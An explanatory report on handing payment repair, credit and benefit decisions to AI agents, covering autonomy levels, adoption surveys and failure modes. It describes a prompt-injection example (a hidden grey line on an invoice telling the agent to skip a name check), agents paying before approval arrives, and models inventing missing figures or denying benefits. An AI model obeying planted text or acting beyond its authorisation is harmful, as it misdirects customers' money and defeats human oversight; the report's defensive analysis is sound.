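# Delegating critical data and operations in banks and government to AI agents: risks, safeguards and precedents

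## What it means to hand an operation to an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools. A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that takes in text and produces text. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a database query, a payment instruction or an email. An institution hands an operation to an agent when it lets the agent use tools to make changes, such as sending a payment or reducing a benefit award, without a clerk entering the instruction. A UK survey summarised in The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) found that banks already use agents widely, but mostly to support decisions that people still make and carry out.

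"AI agent" has no agreed definition. *Agentic AI* (2026), from France's data protection authority, CNIL, cites an OECD report that found around ten competing ones. *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), observes that older rules-based workflows with little real autonomy are increasingly labelled "agentic". Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales, also uses the term broadly, counting programs that follow rules as "simple agents" alongside systems that plan and choose their own tools. The narrower sense, which covers only systems that pick their own steps, is more useful here because nobody can work out what such a system will do by reading a rule, as they could with a rule-following program.

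### The agent cycle

The language model at the centre of an agent can only write text. An ordinary program around it does everything else, and the two take turns.

The program first gives the model a goal ("repair the next payment in the queue"), the institution's standing instructions, and a description of each tool. The model writes a plan, or just the next step. If that step needs a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format that names the function and its input values. The program runs the function on the bank's or agency's system and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the whole text and writes the next step. This continues until the model writes that it has finished, or until the program stops it at a set limit on steps or time.

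The model never touches the payment system. It writes a request, and the surrounding program either carries the request out or refuses. The institution can therefore set hard limits in ordinary code that nothing the model writes can change. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) makes a similar separation. It divides a financial agent into four layers (data perception, reasoning, strategy generation, and execution with control) and puts approval steps, limits, audit logs and emergency stops in the last. Gong also distinguishes the action an agent proposes from the action that actually happens. Two agents may propose the same trade but differ sharply in how fast, and at what size, it reaches the market. The paper is about trading, but the same distinction applies to an agent working in a tax office.

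In larger set-ups, several agents work in sequence, each taking the previous one's output as its input. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) treats this arrangement as a hidden layer of policy, because changing which agent acts first or what information each one receives can change the financial outcome even when the underlying model stays the same.

### How an agent differs from older automation

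Gong describes three generations of financial automation, which automated rules, then predictions, then whole workflows. One stuck payment is enough to show the difference.

A fixed-rule program might contain the line "if the country code is missing and the bank identifier contains one, copy it across". It applies that rule without error every time, but rejects any payment with a problem its author did not foresee. A scoring model might take in the payment's details and return 0.83 as the probability of fraud, and a person or another program then has to decide what to do about it. A chatbot can explain to a clerk what the rejection code means and suggest a fix, which the clerk then makes. An agent looks up the rejection code, searches for the missing detail, corrects the record and releases the payment.

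An agent needs a goal, standing instructions and a set of tools, but it can work without a list of steps. Daniel Roelink, who directs the Office for AI at Digital NSW, overstates this in the agency's *AI for public servants using AI agents* when he says that agents don't need instructions.

In practice, institutions mix all of these, as Gong notes. A payment agent may well call a scoring model as one of its tools.

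### One payment repair from start to finish

This example uses a fictional bank and made-up numbers. Some of the bank's outgoing payments get stuck because a detail is missing or wrong, and an AI agent repairs 2,000 of them in a ten-hour day. The average payment is $20,000, each repair takes 12 steps (tool calls), and 5% of repairs change the receiving account.

That makes 200 repairs an hour, or one every 18 seconds. The agent handles $40 million a day, using 24,000 tool calls. Most repairs fix something like a missing postcode, and the money still goes to the account the customer named. But 100 repairs a day send money to a different account. If those payments are average-sized, they total $2 million a day.

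Here is one of the 100. A building firm has paid its timber supplier $20,000, and the supplier's bank has sent the money back.

1. The agent takes the next case from the repair queue.
2. It opens the payment record and reads the payer, the supplier, the amount and the account number.
3. It looks up the return code, which means that the receiving account has closed.
4. It checks whether the builder has already paid again by another route. The builder has not.
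5. It retrieves earlier payments to the supplier and finds that all of them went to the closed account.
6. It searches the builder's recent messages to the bank and finds one with an invoice attached.
7. It opens the invoice and reads a new account number.
8. It queries a name-checking service, which reports that the new account is in the supplier's name.
9. It runs the sanctions check again for the new receiving bank.
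10. It writes the new account number into the payment record.
11. It releases the payment.
12. It records its reason and closes the case.

Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. The return code at step 3 led to the search at step 6, and a different code would have led to different steps. The steps also differ greatly in their consequences. The first nine leave the payment unchanged, step 10 alters a record that the bank can change back, and step 11 sends $20,000 out of the bank.

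Step 7 is also risky because the model receives the invoice's text together with the bank's own instructions and can't reliably tell them apart. This exposes it to prompt injection, which is text in a document, message or web page that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. A fraudster could add a line in pale grey type at the foot of the invoice, saying that bank staff have already verified the account and that the name check is unnecessary. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework for assessing AI. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, singles out prompt injection as a concern where agents can reach sensitive information or execute transactions, and the repair agent can do both.

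Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access it needs for its task, and only for as long as the task takes. The repair agent has to read the payments in its queue, look up a few related records and correct a handful of fields. It does not need to create payments, open the payroll file or raise its own limits. The law firm Polsinelli advises banks in PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* to test whether their agents have more access than they need. Access can also grow after the bank has set it. In a notice of guidance that it issued with five other security agencies, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) lists privilege escalation, in which a program gains more access than its owner granted, among the new risks of agents. Least privilege would not stop the grey line on the invoice from working, but it would limit the damage to what the repair agent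 can reach.

### Four levels of autonomy

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment, and the car industry has its own levels for self-driving. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues proposed five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), named for the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. The FCA's review adopts those five. Han uses four levels, which suit an institution better because each is defined by what the agent may do: assist, recommend, act with approval, or act without approval.

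The table applies the four levels to two tasks. The credit column follows Han. The benefits column is an invented parallel, in which a claimant reports a change in income, and the safeguards are illustrative.

| Autonomy level | Loan application | Benefit claim after a change in income | Safeguards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieve the applicant's credit data | Gather payslips and claim history for the caseworker | Reliable sources; narrow access to personal data |
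| Recommend | Recommend terms | Propose a new award, with reasons | The above, plus the underlying evidence in front of the person deciding |
| Act with approval | Issue the terms that an underwriter has approved | Change the award once the caseworker approves | The above, plus a technical block until approval, and an approver with time and authority to refuse |
| Act without approval | Approve, deny or price the loan | Change or stop the award and send the letter | The above, plus hard limits, live monitoring, a way to halt and reverse, and a record good enough for an appeal |

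The model can be identical in all four rows. Suppose it misses one payslip. At the assist level, the caseworker gets an incomplete file and may notice, particularly if she knows the claimant is paid weekly. At the recommend level, she gets a finished figure with plausible reasons attached, which makes it tempting to accept. The FCA review lists over-reliance and weak challenge among the risks once AI starts to recommend. If she only clicks to approve, she can catch the error only if she opens the file first. If the agent acts without approval, it cuts a family's income because of the missing payslip before anyone at the agency has looked.

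Two common phrases describe the human's position. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the agent carries it out. With a human on the loop, a person watches actions as they happen and can intervene. The *Agentic AI addendum introduction* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes on-the-loop oversight as one acceptable form for agents that run autonomously. Neither arrangement guarantees much by itself. At the fictional bank, one person watching every repair would have 18 seconds for each. According to Steptoe, the OCC's framework covers whether staff have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene.

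At Feng and colleagues' approver level, the agent requests a person's involvement only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or meets a condition that calls for approval. In the four-level scheme, this combines acting with approval and acting without it. Suppose the payment agent waits for a clerk on the 100 account changes but releases the other 1,900 payments alone. The statement that "the agent has a human in the loop" would then be true of only 5% of its work. It is safer to give a level to each operation than to the agent as a whole.

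The OCC's framework supports the same conclusion. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that examiners may consider how serious and how reversible an action is, how much autonomy and permission the system has, and how sensitive the data are. By these criteria, a simple rules-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents, so the most sophisticated system does not necessarily need the most supervision. The framework guides examiners and imposes no new requirements on banks.

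### Why banks and government are a special case

Much of this would apply equally to a furniture retailer. Banks and public bodies differ in what lies behind the tools.

Bank and government records are authoritative. For practical purposes, the entry in a bank's ledger is the customer's balance, and a benefits file determines whether someone receives money for rent. If an agent enters a wrong figure in either, other offices and programs treat it as correct, and the person affected has to prove it wrong.

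A bank may not be able to recover a payment once it has been sent. It can ask the receiving bank to return the money, but a thief will have moved it on, and an honest recipient may have spent it. A late correction does not fully repair an underpayment either, because it cannot undo consequences such as a missed rent payment. In the FCA's review, firms are expected to automate more where a task is routine and easy to reverse, with stronger controls where the sums are large or the customer's outcome is at stake. *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, published by The Paypers, reports that the regulator's main concern in later guidance was agents that go beyond providing information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

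People also cannot withhold the data. A shopper who dislikes a shop's questions can leave, but a taxpayer has to declare income, a claimant has to describe her household and perhaps her health, and a bank has to identify its customers. These people did not choose the agent that reads their records, and mostly have no way to refuse it.

Finally, the decisions have to be lawful, and the institution has to be able to give its reasons. A lender that declines an application must explain why and, under guidance on model risk, be able to show how it reached the decision. In Han's experiment on credit data from the scoring company FICO, a routine refresh of the model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor who has only the refreshed model cannot reproduce the original refusal, and the new model's explanation does not account for it. This one case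 doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but it can occur wherever a lender applies a cut-off to scores from a model that changes. Han defines the Verifiability Gap as the evidence that the agent's authority requires minus the evidence that the institution has kept, or zero if it has kept enough. The gap is measured for each decision, so a lender can treat its applicants fairly overall and still be unable to justify one refusal. An outside supplier can create a gap by updating a model, even if the bank changes nothing. The same would apply to a benefits office, where a claimant who appeals in spring against a cut made in autumn needs the reasons from autumn rather than a newer model's account of the case.

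## Which banks and public bodies use agents, and how much the agents do alone

In a detailed 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the UK financial firms that answered had AI agents in use, but only 2% had agents with "broad autonomy". The 80% includes firms whose agents only advise staff, and the 2% can leave out a firm whose agent sends money without approval, if a person has to approve some of the agent's other actions.

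### What banks have their agents doing

The US bank BNY calls its agents "digital employees". Picker and Shah (2026), in *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps*, counted 134 of them and reported that people had done some of their jobs a year earlier. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* reports a rise from 70 agents to more than 130 in under a year, and Business Chief's *BNY CEO* reports 140. The bank also has roughly 48,100 human staff, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026).

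Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reports that these agents have logins, email addresses, human managers and performance reviews. A clerk can handle only a limited number of cases in a day, while one agent might handle ten or ten thousand, so the count of 134 is a poor measure of how much of the bank's work they do.

Rachel Lewis, BNY's head of payment operations, oversees nine digital employees as well as thousands of people. She told Picker and Shah that the agents do very specific, repetitive tasks. One of the jobs Axios lists is payment remediation, which is close to what the fictional repair agent does. In *Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking*, Bousquette reports that the bank's chief information officer said its agents work autonomously in areas such as coding and validating payment instructions. Validating an instruction means checking it before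 the bank acts on it. An agent can do this alone without having the power to release the payment, so the statement doesn't establish whether money can leave BNY without a person's approval.

The approval step is clearer for client enquiries. Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, a supplier's account of BNY, gives the example of a fund manager in Hong Kong who emails at 2 am New York time to ask why a transfer hasn't settled. The agent reads the message, judges its urgency, pulls records from several systems and drafts a reply. It then queues the draft, still unsent, for a human manager to review.

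BNY also has agents beyond the 134 with job titles. Its staff, including people who are not engineers, build their own on an internal platform called Eliza, according to BNY's *AI In the Next Phase*. A review of what agents can reach inside BNY would have to cover these too. The bank had 75% more "AI solutions" in production at the end of one year's third quarter than in the quarter before, though that term covers more than agents.

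Goldman Sachs also has agents that are starting to handle core operational work, InvestmentNews reports. But Goldman, JPMorgan, and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times. This limit on trading does not establish what agents at these firms may do alone when they reconcile accounts or vet clients.

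In Hong Kong, client vetting is among the first uses of agents, though much of this use is still only intended. A study from the research arm of the city's Academy of Finance found that institutions were prioritizing internal work with many set steps, including back-office operations, customer identity and anti-money-laundering checks, and risk management. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*, a news report on the study, adds that over 70% of institutions were interested in exploring agents for opening accounts and monitoring transactions within three to five years.

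Agents that pay on a customer's behalf are at an earlier stage. According to The Legal 500, the FCA told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that applications to its AI testing schemes had risen by about half in a year and included several pilots of such payments.

### What the UK survey measured

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, on 26 October 2026. They received 196 responses from banks, insurers, investment firms and others, and 86% of respondents reported using AI. The share was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, but the regulators warn that the respondents and the questions have changed.

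Only 105 of the 196 firms completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents. The 80% refers to those 105, so about 84 firms had an agent. The share across all 196 lies between 43%, if none of the other 91 had an agent, and about 89%, if all of them did.

DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown by autonomy, as shares of the 105:

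| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

A firm with several agents can appear in more than one row. The last three rows add up to 70%, and the largest is 46%, so between 46% and 70% of the firms have agents that do more than support decisions.

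The survey counted firms, so it can't give the share of agents that act without approval, let alone the share of actions. The agents in the third row need approval for "certain actions", so they presumably take others without it. On that reading, at least 22% of the firms already let an agent take some actions without approval, far more than the 2% that made the headlines.

The fictional bank's use of agents would also look modest. If its agent needs a clerk's approval only for changes of account, it still sends $38 million of the daily $40 million alone. The bank would tick "conditional autonomy", which would leave the 2% unchanged.

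Firms' answers about particular tasks are a better guide to how rare such an agent is. DIGIT reports that at most 9% of firms used agents to start payments, place trades or sign off decisions about customers, or planned to in the coming year. Agents for office productivity and coding were the most common. Agents already sent automated messages to customers at 16% of firms, or 34% including planned uses. The 9% figure depends on how firms read the question. A bank with a repair agent might answer that the agent doesn't initiate payments, since the customer does.

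A few firms also account for much of the activity. The ten respondents with the most AI systems held 43% of all reported systems and 62% of the systems that firms rated highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). If one very large bank gave its agents much more authority, the share of firms with autonomous agents would rise by about one percentage point, however many customers were affected.

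Some of the restraint comes from inside the firms. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers, and its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) says that risk teams' caution may be delaying AI projects. The teams were short of AI skills and wanted to be able to show that they met supervisors' expectations. Participants disagreed about whether this much caution was right. The skills shortage, at least, is temporary, so the low level of autonomy may be too. Another 14% of firms in the full survey planned to deploy their first agents within a year.

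### Why other surveys give different figures

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers far more countries. Its industry sample has 352 firms, of which 203 are fintechs (technology-led financial companies) and 149 are traditional institutions. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets standards for financial regulation, cited the report's figures when it proposed guidance on AI in June 2026 (Reuters, 2026).

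The findings on client vetting come from a survey by Hong Kong's Academy of Finance. The city's markets regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission, has a separate survey, and HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports its results. CIO Dive reports a fifth figure, from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group.

| Survey | Who answered | Timing | Firms with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA | 105 UK firms | Published October 2026 | 80% deployed; a further 14% planning to |
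| Cambridge | 352 firms worldwide | October 2025 to January 2026 | 52%, of which 23 points scaling or transforming and 29 piloting |
| Securities and Futures Commission | 20 large institutions and their 78 Hong Kong affiliates | July to August 2026 | 30% in use; a further 25% piloting |
| Hong Kong Academy of Finance | Financial institutions in Hong Kong | January to July 2026 | 13% adopted; a further 56% planning to |
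| Cloud Security Alliance | Financial services firms | Published June 2026 | 62% deployed |

More than half of the Cambridge figure of 52% consists of firms running pilots, and only 23% of firms had moved on to wider use. Use was more common among fintechs (57%) than traditional institutions (45%). The sample also leans towards small companies, as 37% of the firms had about 50 staff or fewer. The centre sent its questionnaire through partner organisations and LinkedIn, and it warns that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to reply. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of agent use at the world's large banks.

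The two Hong Kong results differ widely, even though they come from the same year. Institution size probably explains part of the gap, since the regulator asked only large groups and their affiliates. The regulator also did its fieldwork later, when 95% of its respondents expected to speed up their use of AI over the following twelve months.

The Cloud Security Alliance found that 93% of firms with agents, or 58% of all the firms it surveyed, gave those agents autonomy. The UK survey's figure is 2%, but it counts only broad autonomy. Between 46% and 70% of the UK firms had agents that could do more than support a decision, a range that includes the Alliance's 58%. The two surveys covered different firms, so the match may be luck, but the wording of the questions could explain most of the difference between 58% and 2%.

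### How much of the adoption is real

Sceptics suspect, with some reason, that many firms have relabelled ordinary software as "agents" and that surveys count it as such. The FCA noticed this relabelling in its review of AI in retail finance, and Bousquette found that banks don't clearly agree on what to call these systems.

The suspicion can be tested against the FSB's strict definition of agentic AI, which TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and execute complex high-level goals independently. An agent that only recommends would not meet this definition. Excluding such agents would lower the UK figure from 80% to 70% at most, and possibly to as little as 2%, depending on how strictly "independently" is read. A program that executes actions within predefined rules may well be the sort of older automation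 that the sceptics have in mind.

The Cambridge answers also give some reason for doubt. Of the firms surveyed, 53% spent under $100,000 a year on AI, yet they reported high maturity in generative and agentic AI. The centre's explanation, that suppliers now sell these tools ready-made, is plausible. But a firm that has switched on an agent in its office software can give the same answer as one that has connected an agent to its payment system. In the same survey, 81% of firms expected agentic AI to be "meaningfully achieved" by 2030. Half of the firms already claimed to use it, so many may not have regarded the current version as true agentic AI.

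Surveys by suppliers need more care because the results tend to suit the supplier. Computer Weekly reports that the software company Finastra found 99% of UK financial firms using AI, compared with 86% in the official survey. SaaScada, which sells the central software that runs bank accounts, found that old systems were holding banks back. It surveyed 150 innovation leaders at UK banks with balance sheets of up to £100 billion, and only 31% said their bank was actively deploying any type of AI in core operations or decisions. The Paypers' *SaaScada finds UK banks unprepared for agentic AI* also reports that between 37% and 42% still relied heavily on manual work for tasks such as standing orders and direct debits.

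SaaScada has an obvious interest in that result, but it fits the official survey better than it first appears. A bank whose agents mostly help staff write code and find documents can truthfully report both that it has deployed agents and that it has no AI in its core operations.

On 1 April, the Bank of England wrote in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the evidence suggested firms had not yet adopted more advanced forms of AI. Less than seven months later, its survey found agents at 80% of full respondents. Firms may have moved very fast in between, or the Bank may have been referring in April to something more capable than the typical agent in the survey.

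Particular deployments are the strongest evidence that agents are in live use, so sceptics are wrong if they mean that agents exist only in pilots and press releases. The industry body techUK says the deployments in its *Agents of Change* (2026) are live, including ones in fraud, customer operations, capital markets, insurance and payments. BNY has agents in production that work on payments. The sceptics have a stronger case about autonomy, because an 80% adoption rate doesn't show that 80% of firms have handed over an operation to agents.

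### Regulators and other public bodies

The FCA says it intends to become an "agentic regulator". Its main project is a "market first responder" agent to supervise around 9,000 small firms that report their transactions in wholesale markets, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Agentic AI: From Personal Assistant to UK Supervisory Tool*. The FCA receives about a billion rows of data a day and wants the agent to help it act faster against market abuse, such as insider dealing. It is also building AI tools to oversee the 60,000 legal and accounting firms that come under its anti-money-laundering supervision in 2028.

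The stated aim is to free supervisors for more complex work. But no team of people could read a billion rows a day, so by flagging suspicious trades, the agent would in practice decide which firms supervisors look at. A supervisor can review and dismiss a mistaken flag, but may have no file to review if the agent misses a firm. The review that recommended this kind of supervision focused instead on the risk of flagging too much. It said that the FCA must set its thresholds carefully, so that closer monitoring doesn't discourage firms from taking reasonable risks.

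The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) plans "customised agentic AI to detect consumer harms at scale". It already has a tool that scans public tender data for signs of collusion between bidders, though such a tool need not be an agent. The CMA says its technology "complements, rather than replaces" legal and economic analysis. The Serious Fraud Office has promised an AI roadmap and wants to use automation to analyse intelligence. Under these plans, software would find suspects and people would build the cases against them.

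Of the 130 central banks and financial regulators in the Cambridge survey, 48% were only exploring AI or had no involvement with it, 33% were piloting it and 18% were scaling it up. These figures cover all kinds of AI, so agents would account for only part of them. The most common supervisory use was watching markets for misconduct, which 31% had deployed or were piloting, followed by anti-money-laundering supervision at 27%. In richer countries, 33% of regulators had reached an advanced stage, against 10% elsewhere. Among all the regulators, 46% used no cloud computing, and 24% used none of the large general-purpose models on which agents run.

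Financial regulators mostly supervise firms, while tax and benefits offices make large numbers of decisions about individual people's money. Slow adoption among regulators is therefore weak evidence about the rest of government.

### Which benefits anyone has measured

The largest figures are projections. Boston Consulting Group, which advises banks on technology, estimates that AI could bring retail banks more than $370 billion a year in profit by 2030 and beyond, according to The Business Times' *Banks enter a critical era of AI adoption*. The estimate covers all AI, not just agents, and nobody can check it yet.

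UK firms surveyed about AI rated efficiency, automation and productivity as its main current benefits. In the Cambridge survey, 75% of firms reported a productivity gain in back-office and operations roles, while 40% reported an increase in profits and 43% reported no change. The survey covered a single point in time, so it can't establish that AI caused the increases, and these results don't separate agents from other AI. The value of AI was difficult to measure for 55% of firms and for 76% of large institutions, which have the most money at stake.

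BNY has the most concrete results. Microsoft reports that payment validations that used to take five or six minutes now clear in under 30 seconds, open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%, and client enquiries that once waited for days are answered the same day. These are operational measures, but they come from a supplier with a commercial interest in the results. Forrester also cites the bank's 21% growth in pre-tax income as a sign that its use of agents is working. That growth is very weak evidence of the effect of BNY's 130 agents, because a bank's income also depends on interest rates, markets and many other factors.

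A bank also can't tell whether its agent pays for itself until it knows how often the agent is wrong, which is harder to measure than speed. A validation time of 30 seconds doesn't show the error rate. Suppose the fictional bank saves five minutes on each of its 2,000 daily repairs. That comes to 167 hours of work, worth about $8,300 a day if a clerk costs $50 an hour. A single $20,000 payment sent to the wrong account and never recovered would cancel more than two days of savings.

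## How agents go wrong in payments, records and public decisions

An agent that repairs payments or handles benefit claims can fail in six main ways. Its errors can accumulate over many steps. It can misread data and give no sign of doubt. It can follow instructions that an outsider has planted in its input, act beyond its authority, repeat one error across thousands of cases, or produce wrong results that look like normal work. One incident often combines several of these failures. Most of the evidence comes from simulated institutions, because few banks or agencies publish error rates for live agents.

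### Errors that accumulate over steps

The fictional bank's agent takes 12 steps to repair a payment, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the repair. Suppose that each step goes right 99.9% of the time, and that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another no more and no less likely. The chance that all 12 go right is then 0.999 multiplied by itself 12 times:

0.999^12 ≈ 0.988

So 98.8% of repairs succeed, and about 24 of the day's 2,000 fail. The result depends heavily on the reliability of each step:

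| Reliability per step | Repairs with no wrong step | Failed repairs per day |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.6% | 227 |
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 24 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 2 |

A repair counts as failed here if at least one step is wrong, even if the error costs no money. A typing error in the closing note at step 12 does little harm. But if the agent overlooks at step 4 that the builder has already paid again, the supplier gets $20,000 twice. In a benefits agency, an agent that opens last month's payslip instead of this month's could underpay the family, even if it makes no other mistake in calculating the award, updating the file and sending the letter.

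An agent's steps aren't independent, because it reads its own earlier output before each new step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examines failed runs on three tests of agents. Earlier mistakes appeared to have led to later ones in roughly 20% of the failures on general research questions, 48% on simulated household tasks and 33% on online shopping. These are rough estimates, since deciding which step was wrong is partly a matter of judgement.

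The agent makes 24,000 tool calls a day, so an error rate of one per thousand gives an average of 24 errors a day, whether or not the errors are correlated. But correlation changes how many repairs they spoil. If each early error leads to two more in the same repair, the 24 errors fall in only eight repairs, though those eight are harder to correct.

Mistakes can also cluster on particular days, so the average error rate is a poor guide to the worst day. If mistakes are independent, between 14 and 34 repairs fail on about 95% of days, and the bank can plan for that. But if a return code changes its meaning and the agent misreads it every time, all 2,000 repairs could fail on one day, and the whole $40 million would pass through faulty repairs. If the previous 83 days had no failures, the average would still be about 24 a day.

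The research so far suggests that agents' errors cluster. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long agent tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline assumption that nobody has confirmed. In one experiment it describes, agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered from them.

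*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) found a similar pattern in document editing. The study gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers. Each edit came with a second instruction to reverse it, such as splitting a ledger by expense category and then merging it again, so a perfect model would return the original. After ten of these pairs, three leading models had lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average. About 80% of the damage across the models came from a few severe failures, each lowering the score by at least ten points out of 100. Otherwise, the models often made almost no errors.

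The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8% after the first pair of edits. After ten pairs it scored 81%, higher than the 72% it would have scored if it had lost the same share each time. The 25% figure will soon be out of date, because stronger models have appeared since and the scores of OpenAI's models had already risen from 15% to 72% in 16 months.

The assumed 99.9% per step may still be too high. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four current models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, including reconciling returned purchases, paying off loans and dividing a partnership's assets. Each model attempted each task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts. The models fully completed between 34% and 55% of attempts on tasks with a single instruction, and between 36.5% and 44% on tasks where a simulated colleague supplied information and changed the instructions along the way.

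If a task consisted of 12 independent steps, a 55% success rate would mean about 95% reliability per step. Most of the repair agent's cases are much easier than these tasks, so this isn't an estimate of its reliability. But it suggests that a bank should measure its agent's reliability before assuming it is 99.9%.

One successful run is also weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Grok 4.7 completed 22 of the 25 tasks with a simulated colleague at least once, but none of them in all eight runs. The most consistent result came from GPT-6.1 Sol, which completed eight of the 25 single-instruction tasks in every run.

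*Bank-World* has its own weaknesses. It is one person's preprint, and language models, including some of those tested, helped write the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the four models tested, also did part of the grading. Claude Opus 5.5, another of the four, graded the same attempts and agreed about 98% of the time on whether an attempt had fully succeeded, but two models can make the same mistakes. Outsiders can't rerun the tasks because Rupawalla keeps them private.

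### Confident misreading of data

A language model writes text that plausibly follows from the text before it. If a document lacks a figure that the model needs, a plausible continuation is often an invented figure that looks exactly like a real one. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) says fluent output fails in financial work partly because models tend to fill gaps with likely content instead of flagging them.

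In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a program that used OpenAI models to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. The VA runs hospitals and other services for former members of the armed forces. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the resulting list, and reported that June that the program had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

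The models received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. According to ProPublica's analysis of the instructions, the models sometimes worked from an outdated version of a contract or picked up an irrelevant number from the page. Accurate values were available in public databases. One contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients. The model marked every field "not found" but still concluded that the VA could cancel the contract, on the assumption that it covered administrative services.

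The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. That doesn't establish that the program caused the cancellations. Lavingia said that no contract ended without human review and that VA staff corrected the wrong values. The VA described several rounds of review by its experts and senior staff. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the agency's lists of cancelled contracts were incomplete. ProPublica later reported that Democratic members of a Senate committee had counted 655 cancellations, dozens more than the VA had disclosed.

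Lavingia's program ran the same two stages for every contract and produced a recommendation, so it was not an agent in the narrow sense. An agent with permission to cancel contracts could have misread them in the same way and cancelled a hospital's contracts without review.

Lavingia also used old, cheap models, and a newer one would probably extract contract values more accurately. But better models don't reliably recognise when a fact is missing. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues tested this with the help of Colorado's labour department (*Learning When Not to Decide*, 2026). They wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits and withheld essential facts from 56% of them, so the correct answer to those was to ask for more information. They gave four AI systems the relevant law and the department's official guidance.

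The systems were right 84% to 90% of the time on complete cases, but averaged 15% on incomplete ones because they usually gave a decision anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused benefits in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a fact that would disqualify the claimant. An agency relying on such a system could deny benefits to people whose only problem was a missing form.

Explicit instructions to hold back when facts were missing raised GPT 5.2's accuracy on incomplete cases from 30% to 90%, but lowered its accuracy on complete ones from 85% to 68%. A staged process worked better, scoring 89% on both kinds of case. The model listed what the law required, checked each item against the facts, and reviewed the gaps before deciding. Real files may be harder, since they contain contradictory accounts as well as missing facts.

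A misreading by an agent can lead a bank to lend beyond a limit. One *Bank-World* task required the agent to work out how much money was available before paying suppliers, and all 32 attempts failed that check. In one failure that Rupawalla traced, the agent opened the loan record and read how much the customer had already drawn, but left that amount out of the calculation.

### Prompt injection

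Repairing payments and assessing claims is mostly a matter of reading what other people have sent, so an institution can't prevent prompt injection, such as the grey line on the builder's invoice, by keeping outside text away from its agents.

Institutions can reduce the amount of document text that reaches an AI agent. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe a live system they deployed to vet applicants for a consumer credit product. An earlier stage extracted the required fields from each document, so the model never saw the whole page. This lowered the risk of misleading text reaching the model but didn't remove it, since a field can itself contain such text.

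If such text caused the lender to refuse an applicant, the lender would break US law even if nobody lost money. The law requires it to send the applicant reasons that accurately describe what it considered, but it would send the reasons in its own records, which would be wrong. Guda and colleagues derive this from the legislation rather than from an actual attack. If they are right, a lender has to try to prevent injections and also be able to discover them afterwards and correct the decisions.

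A benefits office would face a similar problem with statements from employers. If text planted in a statement caused an agent to record that a worker had resigned when she had lost her job, the office might refuse her claim. She would receive a letter about a resignation that never happened, and would have no way of knowing that a sentence in the employer's statement had caused the error.

### Action beyond the authorised scope

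An agent can exceed its authority even when there is no attacker and it has misread nothing. The model may receive both "wait for approval before paying" and "settle this account today" as text instructions, and write a payment request before the approval arrives. The money then goes out unless the surrounding program blocks the request.

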